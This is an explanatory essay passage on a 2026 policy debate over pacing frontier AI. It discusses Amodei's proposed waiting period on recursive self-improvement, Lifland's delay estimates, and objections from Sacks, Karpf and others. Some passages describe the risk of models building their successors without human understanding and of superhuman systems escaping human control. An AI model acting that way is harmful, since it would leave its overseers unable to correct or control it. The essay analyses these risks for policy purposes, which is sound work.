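In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on similar grounds that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier development in general.

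Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from AI that writes routine code for its developers to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei considers the latter dangerous. Current practice lies in between. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, report that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in September, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

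Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before developers could use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. They could still use older models in the meantime. If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, however fast the models worked, so the limit would matter more as the work sped up. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule against unsafe models, because inspectors would need to find out which model did the work and when, but not predict what it might do.

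How well the waiting period works depends largely on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. If the law compared each model only with the one before, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period would prevent this.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

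Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or slightly more, because the company's research continues. All these figures are medians from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland describes those for the 60-to-90-day wait as highly uncertain. The figures also measure only delay, while Anthropic meant to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, which could reduce the risk even if the postponement barely delays dangerous capabilities.

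Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small and rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, and objects that a company racing to lead on safety encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

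According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. A waiting period does not address this, because it slows models' improvement without capping it.

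Critics of regulation, such as David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, object to the whole approach. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can absorb fixed costs that would ruin small ones. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earned $40 million.

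Sacks adds that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. But as written, the waiting period covers only frontier models with much greater capabilities, so most of those businesses would be exempt. His objection would be stronger if lawmakers widened the definition, and there is some pressure to do so. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

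Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but does not think it is enough alone. Liability fits this problem poorly because a model that helps to build its successor may never become a product, and because courts usually award damages after the harm, which is too late for the kind of irrevocable action that worried Wiener.

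Other critics suspect the companies' motives but want stronger government control. In response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that outside monitoring works in banking only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by proposing that the government be able to block training and releases.

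Voluntary restraint is also hard for companies that would prefer to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but no new law had followed by early December.
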